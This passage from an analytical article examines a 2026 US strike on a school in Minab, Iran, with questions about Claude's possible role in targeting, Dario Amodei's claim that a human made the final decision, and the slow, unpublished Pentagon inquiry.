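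Larry Lewis, whose warning about unchallenged assumptions applies closely to Minab, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". One such feature could be an automatic check of every target against public maps, an idea some targeting experts raised with the Los Angeles Times. That check might well have found the Minab school, which had its own website.

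That remedy has a limit. According to CNN, the target software already warned that the intelligence was old, and commanders went ahead anyway. A more specific alert, such as "this building may be a school", would be harder to ignore than a general warning that the data needed checking, but it would still depend on a commander being willing to give up a target.

### What Amodei said in June

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He replied that Anthropic had no access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to Manson and Chang. He called the attack "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He said he thought the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed.

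The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was obeyed. This goes a little too far, because a person can know that a judge signed a warrant without knowing who drafted it. American procedure requires a commander to approve a target, Admiral Cooper had said publicly that people make the final choice, and CNN's sources said in July that senior commanders had approved the strike. Amodei, who qualified his claim with "I think", was probably right that a person made the decision.

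But he had no evidence of his own and was repeating what the military says about its procedures, so his statement should not count as confirmation from Anthropic. He also could not say how much the person relied on Claude, or whether the person looked at anything besides the screen. The Next Web's additional point that a hurried approval may be only nominal is better supported, and Shanahan warned the same month that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgment.

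Amodei added that if Minab did not illustrate why the principle mattered, he did not know what would. It is a strange example, because if a person made the final decision, the principle was followed and the school was still destroyed. He may have meant that people make terrible mistakes even with time to think, so a machine acting alone would be worse. That is plausible, but Minab is not evidence for it. The strike is better evidence that a final human decision gives little protection when the person making it has the wrong information and has not checked it.

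### Where the Pentagon inquiry stands

Bloomberg's investigation reportedly found that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. Cohen's sources said that within a week, the first two stages of the strike assessment had pointed to American responsibility. A source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, adding, "It was obviously old info," as quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

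The formal inquiry has been much slower. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 11 March that it had begun. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May, Cooper said that the work was nearly finished and called the case "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. His description is hard to reconcile with the satellite images, which show a wall between the school and the base. Experts told the Post that being inside a base would not by itself make a school a legitimate target.

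CENTCOM still had the report in July. By then nobody had ordered the third stage of the strike assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the available intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a major strike. They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and Hegseth's department later fired the agency's director. But a US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and needed longer because the failures went back years.

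CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. Lewis had told O'Connor that militaries cannot learn from their mistakes unless they assess the effects of operations involving AI. The US military seems to have done part of that assessment at Minab without sharing the results widely enough to learn from them.

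Members of Congress have pressed for answers since March, when more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a possible war crime. In their letter of 13 July, the 25 senators demanded the complete report, an unclassified version and a plan to prevent another such strike, all by 20 July. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation.

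Trump was asked in July whether he would release the findings and answered, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." They were still unpublished when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.
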